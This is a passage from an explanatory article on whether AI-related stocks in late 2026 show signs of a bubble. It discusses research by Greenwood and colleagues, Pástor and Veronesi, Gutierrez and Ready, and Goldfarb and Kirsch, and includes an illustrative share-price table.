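Applying these results to AI shares in late 2026 requires some care. The index of chip makers that lost a quarter of its value in October and November has not crashed by the study's definition, which requires a 40% fall. One of the study's warning signs is based on how many companies in an industry had issued new shares, not how much money they raised, so the size of Anthropic's record share sale is not a direct match.

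A crash also doesn't prove that buyers were irrational, because investors may have valued an industry sensibly on what they knew and then received bad news. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge this, so their reply to Fama is stronger on whether large falls are partly predictable than on why prices had risen so far.

### When good news makes prices fall

Pástor and Veronesi proposed that prices can rise and collapse even when investors are rational. When a technology is new, nobody knows how productive it will be, and only a small part of the economy uses it. Its failure would leave most people's wealth unaffected, so investors don't demand much extra return for the risk. Once the technology has proved itself and spread, a disappointment would hurt the whole economy, so investors require a higher return and will pay less.

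The effect can be seen in the share-price formula, which divides next year's payout by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. These numbers are for illustration.

| Stage | Expected growth | Required return | Price of a share that will pay $1 next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is new | 5% | 10% | $20.00 |
| Early good news | 6% | 10% | $25.00 |
| More good news, and wide adoption | 6.5% | 12% | $18.18 |

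The price falls by more than a quarter in the last step even though the outlook for the company has improved. Pástor and Veronesi argued that investors can't predict such a fall because they don't know in advance which technologies will spread. Historians study railways and the internet because those technologies did spread, so they see the pattern again and again. Pástor and Veronesi found support for their model in American share prices from the railway era and from 1992 to 2005.

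Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and reached a different conclusion. In the model's standard version, prices rose and collapsed only if the economy had to decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news could change the decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, and the required return jumped. If companies could adopt the technology when they chose, as they can in reality, the required return rose gradually and prices kept going up.

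Gutierrez and Ready also checked what happened to profits. If Pástor and Veronesi were right, internet companies' shares should have fallen while their prospects were still improving. Instead, profitability dropped sharply as the shares collapsed. For AI-related companies, prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, with no sign of good news pushing prices down. Gutierrez and Ready concluded that this mechanism is unlikely to be the reason if an AI bubble bursts.

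Their AI data come from companies held by five AI-themed funds. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed at the time, so the results are weak evidence about the labs. The data also end before the sell-off of autumn 2026, which would fit Pástor and Veronesi's explanation only if forecasts of AI companies' profits kept rising while their shares fell.

### Technologies that never had a bubble

For their 2019 book *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland compared 88 technologies from about 150 years of history. They included many that never set off a boom, to avoid studying only the famous cases. They found that bubbles were more likely when nobody knew how the technology would make money, when investors could buy shares in companies that specialized in it, when inexperienced investors were in the market, and when the technology lent itself to an exciting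 story.

In 2025 Goldfarb told *Wired* that AI scored as high as possible on this framework. The weakest of the four conditions at the time was probably the chance to invest in a specialist, since ordinary investors could buy shares in Nvidia or Google but not in the best-known independent labs. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let them buy shares in one of those labs.

The framework doesn't use profits or losses, so it avoids the problem with early losses, but it depends on judgement. Two people could disagree about how uncertain AI's business model is or how inexperienced its investors are, and someone who already suspects a bubble may score it more harshly. A high score also doesn't show when a crash will happen, so investors face the same difficulty that Greenwood and colleagues found in share prices.
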